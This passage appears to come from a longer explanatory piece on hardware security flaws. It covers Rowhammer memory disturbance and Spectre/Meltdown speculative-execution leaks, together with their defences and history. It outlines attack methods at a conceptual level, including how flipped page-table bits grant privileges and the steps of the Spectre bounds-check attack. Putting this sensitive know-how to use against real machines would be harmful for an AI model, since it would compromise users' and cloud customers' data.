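Capacitors also leak when not in use. The standard for DDR3, the generation of memory that Kim and colleagues tested, requires a cell to keep its value for at least 64 milliseconds. Within each 64-millisecond window, the memory controller, usually part of the processor, makes the chip refresh every row by reopening it, which restores its charge.

Programmers work with an abstraction that hides these physical details. In it, memory is a list of numbered addresses. Reading an address changes nothing, and writing to one changes only that address.

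Both rules fail when a program activates a row often enough. As the voltage on its wordline goes up and down, some cells in the neighbouring rows leak much faster than usual, and a few lose their charge before the next refresh. Kim and colleagues suggested three possible causes. The changing voltage may couple into the next wordline and briefly switch its transistors partly on. Some cells may have tiny conductive bridges between them, and the switching may speed up the flow of charge through these bridges. Or the switching may inject energetic electrons into neighbouring rows. At least one large manufacturer confirmed that all three were plausible, but the team had not examined the chips' individual devices and did not claim to know which cause was responsible.

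They were more certain that the cells were losing charge. Some cells use a charged capacitor to represent 1, and others use it to represent 0. The first type flipped almost exclusively from 1 to 0, and the second from 0 to 1. The hammered row kept its data because each activation also restored the charge in its own cells.

### The arithmetic of an attack

A neighbouring row waits up to 64 milliseconds for its next refresh. The number of activations that fit into that time is

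$$\frac{64\ \text{ms}}{50\ \text{ns}} = 1.28\ \text{million}.$$

Kim and colleagues' equipment activated a row every 55 nanoseconds and lost a little time to refresh commands, which reduced the maximum to 1.14 million activations between refreshes. In the most vulnerable of the three modules they studied closely, the first bit flipped after only 139,000 activations. The other two needed 155,000 and 284,000. A program could therefore perform about eight times the lowest of these counts before the next refresh.

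At 55 nanoseconds each, 139,000 activations take 7.6 milliseconds. This agrees with a separate test in which the team shortened the refresh interval until the errors stopped, which happened at 8.2 milliseconds for the worst family of modules.

The team also induced errors on ordinary PCs with a short program that needed no special privileges. The program alternated between two rows of the same bank to make the chip close and reopen them, because reading repeatedly from a row that stayed open caused no errors in a control test. With the memory initially set to all zeros, one 2-gigabyte module had about 11,400 bit flips in a computer with an Intel Haswell processor and 47 in one with an AMD Piledriver processor.

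The processors' speeds probably explain much of this difference. The Intel machine made 12.3 million memory accesses per second and the AMD machine 6.1 million. If every access opened a row, each of the two rows received about 390,000 activations per refresh window on the Intel machine and 195,000 on the AMD one, which is not far above the threshold for that family of modules. The same module produced millions of errors when the team tested it on their own equipment, which could access it faster.

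### The 2014 survey

Kim and colleagues tested 129 modules, containing 972 chips, from three major manufacturers. They induced errors in 110 of the modules, or 85 per cent. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. In the worst case, they could flip one cell in 1,700.

The 85 per cent is a share of their sample, not of all memory then in use. The sample contained large batches of nearly identical modules, including some engineering samples, and the results depended heavily on when the modules were made. Errors typically appeared when a manufacturer moved to a new version of its chip, then declined over the following months. The two newest modules from one manufacturer had one error between them. Kim and colleagues thought that each new manufacturing process was unreliable at first and that the makers gradually improved it.

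Other findings explain why factories had not caught the problem. Manufacturers look for weak cells, which lose their charge unusually quickly when left alone, but these were almost never the cells that flipped. Among roughly a million weak cells in each of the three modules, only 700, 220 and 19 were vulnerable to hammering. Heat, which drains idle cells much faster, hardly changed the number of errors. The number depended strongly on the data in the surrounding cells, and filling alternate rows with zeros and ones caused more than ten times as many errors as filling everything with zeros.

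Error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits, did not fully solve the problem either. The common kind can repair one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detect two. In the worst module, 9.7 million words had a single vulnerable cell, but about 182,000 had two. About 2,300 had three or four, enough for an error to go unnoticed.

### What the industry already knew

DRAM manufacturers had dealt with cells disturbing each other since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, by improving the insulation between cells and screening finished chips for errors. One published production test, called the "hammer", wrote to each cell a thousand times and checked whether its neighbours had changed. A thousand writes is less than a hundredth of the lowest threshold that Kim and colleagues later measured, so a chip could pass and still be vulnerable. In *RowHammer*, a summary of their study,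 Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) added that manufacturers catch most other DRAM failures relatively easily, but a test that revealed every disturbance error could take days or weeks.

By 2012 some engineers at Intel understood the problem precisely, and on 30 June that year the company filed two patent applications. Bains, Halbert and colleagues (2014) proposed that the memory controller should respond to a "row hammer event" by ordering a refresh of the threatened row. Greenfield, Bains and colleagues (2014) proposed counting the accesses to each row and reporting any row that passed a threshold. In a third application, filed that September, Bains and Halbert defined the event as a threshold number of accesses to a row, within a set time, that can corrupt data in a physically adjacent row. This definition accurately describes Rowhammer, and Intel filed it nearly two years before the academic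 paper appeared. The first of these applications became public while the paper was under review.

The academic work had some connection to Intel's. Mutlu (2023), the senior researcher on the 2014 paper, recalls in *Retrospective* that he and three students worked at Intel in 2012. Their interest came from flash memory, where they knew that reading data could disturb nearby cells, and they wondered how common this was in DRAM. They had already built equipment that could control a DRAM chip's timing precisely. Their first paper on the subject, submitted in May 2013, was rejected.

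Rowhammer is an unforeseen use if the test is whether specialists had described the behaviour in print before anyone exploited it, since the patent applications and the 2014 paper came before the first known attack. Engineers had known for decades that neighbouring cells interfere with each other, but not how far the interference had grown in the chips they were selling. For the companies that shipped these chips from 2010, Rowhammer was closer to an unforeseen effect, though they had missed only the size of a known one. Finding out how many activations the newest cells could tolerate would have required a test rig but no new theory. With Thompson's tone discriminator, by contrast, specialists who had the working circuit in front of them still could not identify the cause of its behaviour.

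The effect itself was new, however, to the operating-system developers, who relied on the rule that reading memory is harmless and had little reason to follow the literature on DRAM faults.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Flipping a random bit usually does little more than crash a program. But Kim and colleagues wrote in 2014 that, with some engineering effort, their test program could probably be turned into an attack that takes over a system. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, demonstrated such an attack in March 2015, nine months after the paper appeared.

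Part of their work relied on page tables, which the operating system uses to keep programs out of each other's memory. Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and a page table lists which physical pages a program may use and whether it may write to them. The tables are stored in DRAM, and a program cannot normally edit its own. But a single flipped bit in an entry can change which physical page it points to. If the new page holds one of the program's own page tables, the program can now write to that table and give itself access to any page in the machine, including those of the operating system. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) outlines the same progression, from changing the data that records a user's privileges to changing the page tables.

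The attacker cannot choose which cells are vulnerable, but the same cells tend to flip every time. In Kim and colleagues' tests, more than 70 per cent of the affected cells had errors in all ten rounds. An attacker can therefore look for a useful cell and then try to get the operating system to store something valuable there. Developing this attack took knowledge of operating systems as well as memory chips.

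Later researchers needed less access to the machine. By 2015 a version ran in JavaScript, the language of web pages, and in 2016 another group used Rowhammer to take control of mobile phones. Some attacks read secrets instead of changing data, because whether a cell flips depends partly on the data stored near it.

### Refresh, and the search for a cheaper defence

Once chips were in use, the only practical remedy was to refresh them more often. According to Mutlu, almost all system vendors did this, and Apple credited the 2014 paper when it did so for its computers. But refreshing every 32 milliseconds, twice as often as the standard, would have left errors in most of the vulnerable families in the 2014 survey. Stopping all errors in the worst family would have required a refresh about every 8.2 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues estimated that this would raise the share of time spent on refresh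 from 1.4–4.5 per cent to 11–35 per cent.

They preferred a method called PARA, for probabilistic adjacent row activation. Each time a row closes, the controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability $p$. A given neighbour therefore has a chance of $p/2$ at each closing, and the probability that it goes without a refresh through $N$ activations is

$$\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)^{N}.$$

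With $p = 0.001$ and $N = 100{,}000$, this is about $2\times10^{-22}$. In a simulation with $p = 0.005$, the method slowed programs by only 0.2 per cent on average. The method needs no record of past activations, but the controller has to know which rows are physically adjacent, information that manufacturers did not publish.

These calculations depend on the threshold, which has fallen. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020), for which Mutlu's group and its collaborators tested 1,580 chips of three types, explains that chips become more vulnerable as manufacturers shrink their cells and place them closer together. Mutlu puts the number of activations needed in the most advanced chips, without any defence, at around 10,000, compared with 139,000 in 2014. A program can make 10,000 activations in half a millisecond. Refreshing every row that often would take 128 times as many refreshes as the DDR3 standard,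 which would leave no time for anything else even in a module that normally spends 1.4 per cent of its time on refresh. At this threshold, PARA with $p = 0.001$ would fail to refresh a neighbour in about 0.7 per cent of attempts. Raising $p$ to 0.01 restores the original safety margin but requires ten times as many extra refreshes.

### Target Row Refresh and the attacks that got round it

Manufacturers of DDR4, the next generation, used a more selective defence called *Target Row Refresh* (TRR), in which the chip itself tries to detect rows that are being hammered and refreshes their neighbours. They kept the details secret and, according to Mutlu, claimed that the new chips were free of Rowhammer.

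A chip that tracks only a few rows at a time can miss an attack that uses more. In 2020 Mutlu's group and others published TRRespass, an attack that hammered many rows at once to get around the tracking. The following year they showed that a researcher could work out the hidden tracking rules almost completely from the outside, and so evade them in every DDR4 chip they tested. The Blacksmith fuzzer later found more attack patterns automatically.

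Google's Half-Double attack, disclosed in 2021, flipped bits in a row two places away from the one it hammered. The chip's defence made this easier, because each protective refresh of the row in between also activated that row. In 2014, Kim and colleagues had seen a few errors beyond the immediately neighbouring rows. They thought the most likely explanation was how chips number their rows, but wrote that they could not completely rule out hammering affecting more distant rows.

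DDR5 at first seemed much harder to attack. *ZenHammer* (2024), which brought Rowhammer to AMD Zen computers, reports bit flips on seven of ten DDR4 devices but only one of ten DDR5 devices. SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security* quotes the researchers as saying that attacking the other nine would require more effective access patterns.

### Phoenix

A group from ETH Zurich and Google did so in September 2025. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, worked out how TRR operates in DDR5 chips and found that it had far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals. To hit these blind spots, an attack had to keep in step with thousands of refreshes, so their program corrected its timing when it missed one.

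The attack flipped bits on all 15 of the SK Hynix modules the researchers tested. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* reports that some modules were vulnerable to a pattern lasting 128 refresh intervals, while others needed one lasting 2,608. Attempts to steal a cryptographic key or take over the program that grants administrator rights failed in some experiments, but the researchers could read and write arbitrary memory on every module after between about five seconds and seven minutes. One complete attack obtained administrator rights on a desktop computer with default settings in 109 seconds. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to gain such rights on a standard production desktop with DDR5 memory.

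The vulnerability's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), covers SK Hynix DDR5 modules made from January 2021 to December 2024. The researchers did not test other manufacturers' modules, so those may also be vulnerable. The nine DDR5 devices that withstood ZenHammer are not much reassurance either, because a module that withstands one set of access patterns may fail against another.

Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but reduced performance by 8.4 per cent in the researchers' measurements. DDR5 also provides for refresh management, in which the controller gives the chip extra time to protect rows after heavy activity. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, cites studies that found no processors using it with DDR5, but AMD lists several of its processor families as supporting it. Those controllers may have the feature but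 not use it. Marazzi and colleagues note that DDR5's greater resistance did not come from refresh management commands.

### Graphics cards

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, usually a variety of DRAM called GDDR or, in many data-centre models, HBM. *GPUHammer* (2025), by researchers at the University of Toronto, showed that Rowhammer can work on GPU memory too. They produced only eight flips on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory, at least one in each of the four banks they hammered, but these were enough to reduce the accuracy of a neural network stored on the card. They found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6.

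Three other attacks followed in April 2026, and each reached beyond the graphics card to the rest of the computer. *GDDRHammer et GeForge* (2026), a French news report, describes two of them. The GDDRHammer researchers examined 25 GDDR6 cards and obtained an average of about 129 flips per bank on their experimental setup. That is 64 times as many as before, which is consistent with GPUHammer's eight flips in four banks, or two per bank. GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000. Both attacks corrupted the tables that map the GPU's own memory, which let the card read and write the computer's main memory.

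These two attacks work only if the computer's IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, is off. It is off by default on most machines, according to Хакер's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026). GPUBreach, a third attack, also from Toronto, worked with the IOMMU on. It corrupted data in memory that the card was allowed to reach, and this triggered bugs in Nvidia's driver, which runs with the operating system's full privileges. The attack therefore relied on ordinary programming errors as well as the physical flaw. Google paid the team 600 dollars through its bug bounty programme.

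The flip counts are hard to compare because the teams hammered different cards and different amounts of memory. *GPUThor* (September 2026) describes all earlier GPU attacks as producing tens to hundreds of flips, but press reports gave 1,171 for GeForge. Its method hammers the chosen rows harder than the decoy rows that occupy the card's defences. On four Nvidia workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, it produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, which brings GPUs close to the best results on ordinary memory.

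GPUThor also defeated ECC, which Nvidia had spent a year recommending as the answer to GPU attacks (Amir 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). It caused two or three flips in the same protected block, more than the code could repair, and used them to crash the system or gain extra privileges. The 2014 survey had already found words with two, three and four vulnerable cells in DDR3.

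In 14 months, the known result on one card, the A6000, went from eight flips to a practical attack, with no change in the hardware. The A100 and the RTX 3080 may be more resistant, or nobody may yet have tried the right access pattern on them.

### Other ways to disturb a row

Kim and colleagues compared opening and closing a row rapidly with reading from it many times while it stayed open. Leaving it open caused no errors in their three modules, and they concluded that switching the wordline caused the errors. In 2023 Mutlu's group reported a different effect, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time flips bits in neighbouring rows. *PuDHammer* (2025) treats the two as separate forms of disturbance. Rowhammer depends on how often a row opens, and RowPress on how long it stays open. Holding a row open greatly reduces the number of activations needed to flip bits, in extreme cases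 to one.

In 2025 researchers from the same group described a third effect, ColumnDisturb. It acts along the bitlines, so activating or holding open one row can disturb cells in thousands of other rows that share its columns. It normally takes longer than Rowhammer to flip a bit, and ordinary refresh prevents most of the errors. But the researchers found a few cells in existing DDR4 chips that flipped within the normal refresh window, and the effect was stronger in newer chips.

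Each of these effects undermines an assumption behind existing defences. TRR counts or samples activations and refreshes the adjacent rows, so it doesn't account for how long a row stays open or protect cells hundreds of rows away. Although the 2014 survey was careful and used equipment that could control every command to the chip, researchers took another nine years to identify RowPress and eleven to identify ColumnDisturb. This is some evidence that even people looking for disturbance effects cannot easily list them all in advance, although newer chips may also have made the effects easier to see.

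### Counting activations

The current proposal for a more thorough fix is to count every activation of every row. Kim and colleagues considered this in 2014 and rejected it as too expensive, because a system has millions of rows. Some Intel patent applications had proposed counting only recently used rows. The newer approach stores each row's count in extra cells within the row, so the chip can update it whenever the row opens. When a count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the controller to pause and refreshes the threatened neighbours. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, added this method, called per-row activation counting, to DDR5 in 2024. The change does not protect existing chips, and manufacturers are not obliged to include the counters in every new chip.

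Full counting, unlike TRR, prevents an attacker from hiding a row among decoys. But it protects memory only if the limit is set below the true threshold of the weakest cell, after allowing for RowPress, so it may not be a guarantee.

### Use outside laboratories

Nobody has publicly documented a Rowhammer attack by criminals or a government. As of September 2025, the record for Phoenix listed its state of exploitation as a proof of concept. After the GPU attacks of April 2026, Sims wrote that there had been no reports of Rowhammer in the wild. ZenHammer's researchers described their DDR5 flips as occurring "in the wild", meaning on ordinary commercial computers, not in a real attack.

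The latest statement is in a Russian news report of 29 October 2026, *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026), which says there are no confirmed attacks in real incidents. An attack could still have gone undetected, because a bit flipped by an attacker looks the same as an ordinary memory fault, and a computer without ECC usually keeps no record of either. Hackaday points out that anyone attacking a home user has easier ways to run code on the machine, and that the people most at risk are those who share hardware with strangers, such as cloud customers.

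The defences already have drawbacks for users. Antipov reports that AMD responded to Phoenix by making a more protective refresh mode the default in new firmware for some Ryzen desktop computers. The mode can slow the memory, though nobody has yet published reliable figures for how much. The update may also make computers unstable for some users who had tuned their memory for speed, and switching back to the old mode removes the extra protection.

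## Leaking data through speculative execution (Spectre)

Rowhammer lets a program change data without permission, while Spectre, which researchers made public in January 2018, lets a program work out data that it has no permission to read. The leak comes from speculative execution, a technique that processors use to avoid waiting for memory. It occurs in the processor rather than the memory and does not require weak cells or worn parts.

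### Why processors guess

A processor running at 3 GHz typically takes 200 to 300 clock cycles, or 70 to 100 nanoseconds, to read from main memory. Processors therefore keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Most processors have three levels of cache. Reading from the smallest typically takes four or five cycles, and reading from the largest, which the processor's cores share, takes around 40 or more. Data moves in and out of caches in fixed-size chunks called lines, usually of 64 bytes.

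Programs have no instruction for checking whether data is in a cache, but they can find out by timing a read. A read takes about one nanosecond if the data is cached and about 80 if it isn't, a difference that is easy to measure. If two programs share some memory, such as the code of a common library, one of them can push a line of that memory out of the caches, wait, and then time a read of it. A fast read means the other program used the line in the meantime. Security researchers call this method Flush+Reload.

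Caches do not help when the data a program needs is still in main memory. The delay is worst at a branch, a point where the next instruction depends on a value that has not arrived. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) puts the wait at up to several hundred cycles. While it waits, the processor predicts which way the branch will go from a record of earlier branches, saves a checkpoint of its registers and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was right, it keeps the work. If not, it restores the checkpoint and discards the results, and the discarded work is called transient execution.

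Restoring the checkpoint does not undo changes to the caches. Any data that the discarded instructions fetched from memory is still there.

### The bounds check, step by step

Kocher and colleagues' first example exploits an ordinary safety check. A program holds a list of 16 numbers and lets outsiders look up an entry by its position. It first checks that the position is within the list, because otherwise an outsider could ask for position 5,000 and read whatever lay further along in memory, perhaps part of a password. The program then uses the number it found as a position in a second table, which has 256 entries, each on its own cache line.

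1. **Training.** The attacker asks for valid positions several times. The check passes each time, so the branch predictor comes to expect a pass.
2. **Wrong guess.** The attacker makes sure that the length of the list is not in any cache, then asks for the position of a secret byte. The processor has to fetch the length from main memory before it can finish the check. Meanwhile it continues as if the check had passed.
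3. **Forbidden read.** The processor reads the secret byte. If the byte is the letter "e", which computers store as the number 101, the processor goes on to fetch entry 101 of the second table, and this brings the entry into the cache.
4. **Discarded result.** The length arrives and the check fails. The processor restores its registers, and the program carries on as if it had never read the byte.
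5. **Timing measurement.** The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries. Entry 101 comes back quickly and the others take a couple of hundred cycles, so the secret byte was 101.

The attack works because the forbidden read is faster than the check. If the secret byte is already in a cache, the processor can read it in a few cycles while it waits hundreds of cycles for the length. On the laptop that Kocher and colleagues used for most of their tests, the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions inserted between the check and the read. Their unoptimised demonstration leaked about 10 kilobytes per second.

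They also wrote a JavaScript version that let code in a web page read the Chrome browser's private memory. Chrome's developers had made its clock less precise to deter timing attacks, so the researchers timed the attack with a second thread that did nothing but count.

Their other main variant, Spectre v2, targets branches whose destination the program computes as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from past jumps. An attacker can train the predictor with misleading jumps so that the victim transiently runs a fragment of its own code, which the attacker chose because it leaks data. The predictor uses only part of each address to match branches, so the attacker can do this from a different program. Kocher and colleagues confirmed that Spectre affected Intel and AMD processors, as well as ARM-based chips in mobile phones.

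### Why no rule was broken

Programmers rely on the instruction set, the specification of what each instruction does to a processor's registers and memory. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with the microarchitecture, the way a particular processor model implements the instruction set with pipelines, caches and predictors. Designers can change the microarchitecture between models without breaking existing software.

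A processor vulnerable to Spectre follows its instruction set correctly, because every program ends up with the right values in its registers and memory. The instruction set does not specify how long a read takes. The rules for digital logic gates leave a similar gap, because they set only an upper limit on delay. Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed errors in speculation had no security implications, since the processor always reversed them. They argue that sound fixes would require changes to instruction sets, so that hardware and software designers agree on what a processor may leak.

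Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, is more clearly a processor flaw. Operating systems mark their own memory as off limits to ordinary programs. On many Intel processors, a program that tried to read this memory caused a fault, but the processor raised it only when finalising the instruction. By then, later instructions had already used the forbidden data and left a trace in the cache. Canella and colleagues describe this as the processor failing to enforce its own protection boundaries during transient execution. In a Spectre attack, by contrast, the victim reads only data it is allowed to read.

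Meltdown is therefore also easier to repair than Spectre. To stop Meltdown, a chip only has to replace the forbidden data with a dummy value, as AMD's processors already did. Spectre results from prediction itself, which is too useful to give up. According to figures that Canella and colleagues collected, inserting instructions to stop speculation at every branch reduced performance by 62 to 75 per cent on one set of benchmarks. The default Linux defences of 2018 reduced performance by 7 to 16 per cent on Intel machines and 3 to 4 per cent on AMD ones.

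### What specialists knew before 2018

Most of what Spectre relies on had been published years earlier. In 1995 Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell reviewed Intel's x86 processors for security pitfalls and warned that programs could use the caches as a covert channel. That same year, Intel released the Pentium Pro, its first x86 processor with speculative execution. In 2005 and 2006 several researchers, including Daniel Bernstein and the team of Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer, recovered encryption keys through cache timing. Others soon did the same with branch predictors.

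Computer architects also knew that discarded instructions alter the caches. In 2004 Onur Mutlu, later the senior researcher on the first Rowhammer study, co-wrote a paper on how reads along wrongly predicted paths change cache contents, which it treated as a question of performance.

The cache attacks spied on what a program normally did. Spectre required noticing that an attacker could train the predictor to make a program do something it would never otherwise do, and then read the traces. Nobody published this until more than a decade after them.

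Several researchers then found these flaws at almost the same time. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the problem privately to the chip makers. In July Anders Fogh, a security researcher in Germany, described on his blog an attempt to read the operating system's memory through speculative execution on an Intel processor. The attempt failed, but he found evidence that the processor kept executing instructions after the illegal read. Paul Kocher, who had helped to invent power analysis in the 1990s, found Spectre independently of Horn. According to the first version of the Spectre paper, Kocher and his co-authors learned of the overlap with Project Zero only after they had reported their own results. Three groups found Meltdown. The peer-reviewed Spectre paper, published in 2019, lists both Horn and Fogh as authors.

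The bounds-check attack was clearly an unforeseen use of known behaviour. Specialists had described speculation, its effect on caches and the timing of caches, so in principle somebody could have worked out the attack without experiments. Meltdown is a mixed case because it depended on whether a particular chip passed on data before enforcing permissions, which Intel did not document and which differed between manufacturers. Fogh's suspicion was correct, but he needed a more successful experiment to confirm it.

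Several groups discovered Spectre at nearly the same time, which suggests that by 2017 finding it did not require a uniquely gifted researcher. Better timing methods had become common, and work in 2016 on locating the operating system's memory had drawn attention to how processors handle forbidden addresses. The discoverers had also read many of the same papers, so they were less independent than separate groups would normally be. But the long delay before 2017 suggests that more intelligence would have helped. Many capable people, including the processors' own designers, had access to the relevant facts and did not combine them. A better reasoner might have done so ten years earlier. Nobody can test this directly, but the delay is stronger evidence for returns to intelligence than anything in the evolved circuits.

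### A classification that found missing attacks

After the disclosure, new variants appeared quickly, with confusing names. Canella and colleagues set out to organise them by cause, which also tested whether anyone could list such attacks in advance.

"A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses" separates attacks that follow a wrong prediction (Spectre) from attacks that follow a fault (Meltdown). It then divides the Spectre attacks by which of four predictors was wrong. These predictors guess whether a branch will be taken, where a jump will go, where a function will return, and whether a read depends on an earlier write. The first three learn from past branches, and the paper lists four ways to train them. An attacker can use the victim's own branch or a different one that looks the same to the predictor, and can do either from inside the victim's process or from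 another process.

The resulting grid had some empty cells, which the team tested. Published attacks on the predictor for ordinary branches had trained it only with the victim's own branch, from inside the victim's process. The other three ways of training it also worked, on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. The fourth new Spectre method trained the jump predictor with the victim's own branch, and so could get past defences that clear the predictor on entry to the victim.

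The team sorted Meltdown attacks by the kind of fault that preceded the leak and found two more that worked. One bypassed memory protection keys, which let a program restrict access to parts of its own memory. The other bypassed hardware instructions for checking bounds, and worked on both Intel and AMD processors, although many people had believed AMD's were immune to Meltdown-type leaks. Six other kinds of fault, including division by zero and misaligned reads, leaked nothing. The team proposed that faults were the only kind of processor exception that could cause Meltdown, but acknowledged that their experiments might have missed something.

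The classification led researchers to six attacks that others had overlooked, and its negative results gave designers some idea of where not to worry. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong, 2020) used a different classification to judge whether attacks that nobody had yet demonstrated were feasible.

A grid of this kind can only combine causes that its makers already know. Researchers later found that a processor can mispredict on an instruction that is not a branch, which the grid had no place for. Canella and colleagues did recommend testing whether other attacks could leak from further buffers inside the processor. They had already found one such leak and sent Intel a demonstration in March 2018, so Intel's disclosure of a family of these leaks in May 2019 did not confirm a blind prediction. The team also ran the tests for its grids with defences switched off, so the results showed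 ways to attack a processor but not all the ways a defence might fail. Most of the later work on Spectre v2 has been about failed defences.

### Repairs and the attacks that followed

*TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, describes the successive repairs and attacks for Spectre v2. In 2018 Google engineers devised the retpoline, which replaces a vulnerable jump with a return instruction whose prediction is harmless. In 2022 the Retbleed attack showed that returns could be mispredicted too. AMD responded by sending every return in the operating system through one protected location. In 2023 the Inception attack defeated this repair, using the discovery that non-branch instructions can trigger predictions. AMD's next repair, Safe-RET, places a harmless entry in the return predictor just before each return.

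Intel relied mainly on hardware. From late 2018 its processors had a feature called eIBRS, which prevents the operating system from using predictions that an ordinary program has inserted. VUSec's 2022 paper *On the Effectiveness of Hardware Mitigations Against Cross-Privilege Spectre-v2 Attacks* describes a way around it. The predictor selects its entry partly by the history of recent branches, which still included branches from ordinary programs. An attacker could therefore steer the processor towards an unsuitable prediction that the operating system had made itself. Intel added ways to clear or isolate the history, but in 2025 the Training Solo attacks showed that code within the operating system could cause the same mispredictions on its own.

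Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found a flaw in eIBRS, the main defence. Intel's predictors update slightly after the branch they learn from. If the processor switches from an ordinary program to the operating system in that interval, it can label the program's prediction as belonging to the operating system. The attack read arbitrary operating-system memory on six generations of Intel processors, at 5.6 kibibytes per second on one of them. Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, reports that the flaw had been present since Intel introduced eIBRS, more than six years earlier.

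VMScape, also from ETH Zurich, followed in September 2025. Cloud companies run customers' virtual machines on shared computers, under software called a hypervisor. The researchers found that on several generations of AMD processors and one older Intel family, a virtual machine could influence predictions in the part of the hypervisor that runs as an ordinary program. According to the abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering (2025), the attack leaked 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors and exposed disk encryption keys. SecurityWeek reports that it took 1,092 seconds in total to find and read the secret. A 32-byte key takes one second to read at that rate, so the search probably took most of the 18 minutes. The researchers proposed clearing the predictor at selected moments, which hardly slows the machine in common situations.

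### Interrupt Injection

Trujillo and Yan's own attack, published in August 2026, exploits a gap that many of these defences share. Each defence cleans or isolates the predictor shortly before the processor uses it. According to MIT News, the two steps cannot happen at the same instant, even if only a handful of instructions separate them.

Ordinary programs can set timers, and a timer interrupts whatever the processor is doing, including work for the operating system. The researchers timed an interrupt to arrive after Safe-RET had cleaned the return predictor but before the return executed. While the processor handled the interrupt, they used the Inception technique to contaminate the predictor again. Operating-system developers had generally assumed that an interrupt at this point would only add noise.

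On AMD's Zen 2 processors, the attack read operating-system memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97 per cent accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it located the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password, taking 18 minutes. On Intel processors, the researchers caused wrong predictions in the operating system but did not build a complete attack.

The manufacturers disagreed about how much this mattered. AMD chose to fix it in the operating system, and The Hacker News (2026) dates the Linux change to 2 June. When an interrupt arrives during Safe-RET, Linux now completes the sequence's work itself and avoids running a return instruction afterwards, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-68480* (2026), the entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) treats the behaviour as related to scenarios that its guidance already covers and offers nothing further.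 Trujillo and Yan point out that this guidance does not mention interrupts, and that Linux's default defences did not stop the technique.

### Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare runs small JavaScript programs for its customers. Starting a separate operating-system process for each customer would be slow, so tens of thousands of customers can share one, and the JavaScript engine keeps their data apart. Spectre is a particular concern because one customer's code runs in the same process that holds another's secrets.

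Cloudflare removed the obvious means of measuring time. Its clocks do not advance while a program computes, and programs cannot run a second thread as a counter. In 2021, researchers working with Cloudflare still leaked 120 bits per hour by using a remote server to measure time. Cloudflare thought this was probably too slow to be interesting, since memory would usually change before an attacker could read much of it. It did not want to rely on that argument, so it added a system that moves suspicious programs into their own process.

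*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, August 2026) describes an improved attack that leaked up to 12 bits per second at over 99 per cent accuracy. They ran it on Cloudflare's live system, but the target was their own program, in which they had planted a login token. They did the work in 2024 and early 2025.

The researchers had to measure a difference of a few nanoseconds with a network clock whose errors ranged from microseconds to milliseconds. They amplified the difference with a method by Stephen Röttger and Artur Janc, which repeats a pattern of reads that keeps hitting the cache if one particular line is absent and keeps missing if it is present. Each round of misses adds a tiny delay, and after enough rounds the total is large enough for a poor clock to detect.

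The rate is 360 times that of 2021. At eight bits per character, a login token of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits:

$$\frac{8{,}000\ \text{bits}}{12\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 667\ \text{s} \approx 11\ \text{minutes}.$$

At the 2021 rate, the same token would have taken 67 hours. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, one pass would leave about 80 wrong bits, and a login token with any wrong bit is normally useless. Reading every bit five times would take about 56 minutes, and if the errors are independent, taking the majority value for each bit would usually remove them all. The attacker would first have to find the token.

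Cloudflare's detector missed the attack, partly because it moved a program to its own process only after a run had finished, and a run could last many hours. Cloudflare has since changed this. In September 2025 it also began using memory protection keys to separate customers' data. Canella and colleagues had bypassed these keys on a 2017 Intel server processor, though newer Intel models block that attack in hardware. Schwarzl and Pedersen say the keys reduce what can leak but are not a complete solution.

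### New mechanisms and variants of old ones

Few of the named attacks added a new mechanism, so the processor has produced fewer surprises than the list suggests. The times below are for reading a 1,000-character token once, and exclude finding it and correcting errors.

| Attack | Barrier crossed | Reported rate | Time for token | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds-check demonstration, 2018 | Limits on a lookup inside one program | About 10 KB/s | 0.1 seconds | Using wrong predictions to leak data |
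| Cloudflare Workers, 2021 | Between customers in one process | 120 bits/hour | 67 hours | Remote clock for a known leak |
| Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | Program to operating system | 5.6 KiB/s | 0.2 seconds | Late updates that get the wrong label |
| VMScape, 2025 | Virtual machine to hypervisor | 32 bytes/s | 31 seconds | A boundary that existing defences missed |
| Interrupt Injection, 2026 | Program to operating system | 5.47 bytes/s | 3 minutes | Interrupts that undo a defence |
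| Cloudflare Workers, 2026 | Between customers in one process | Up to 12 bits/s | 11 minutes | Better amplification of a known leak |

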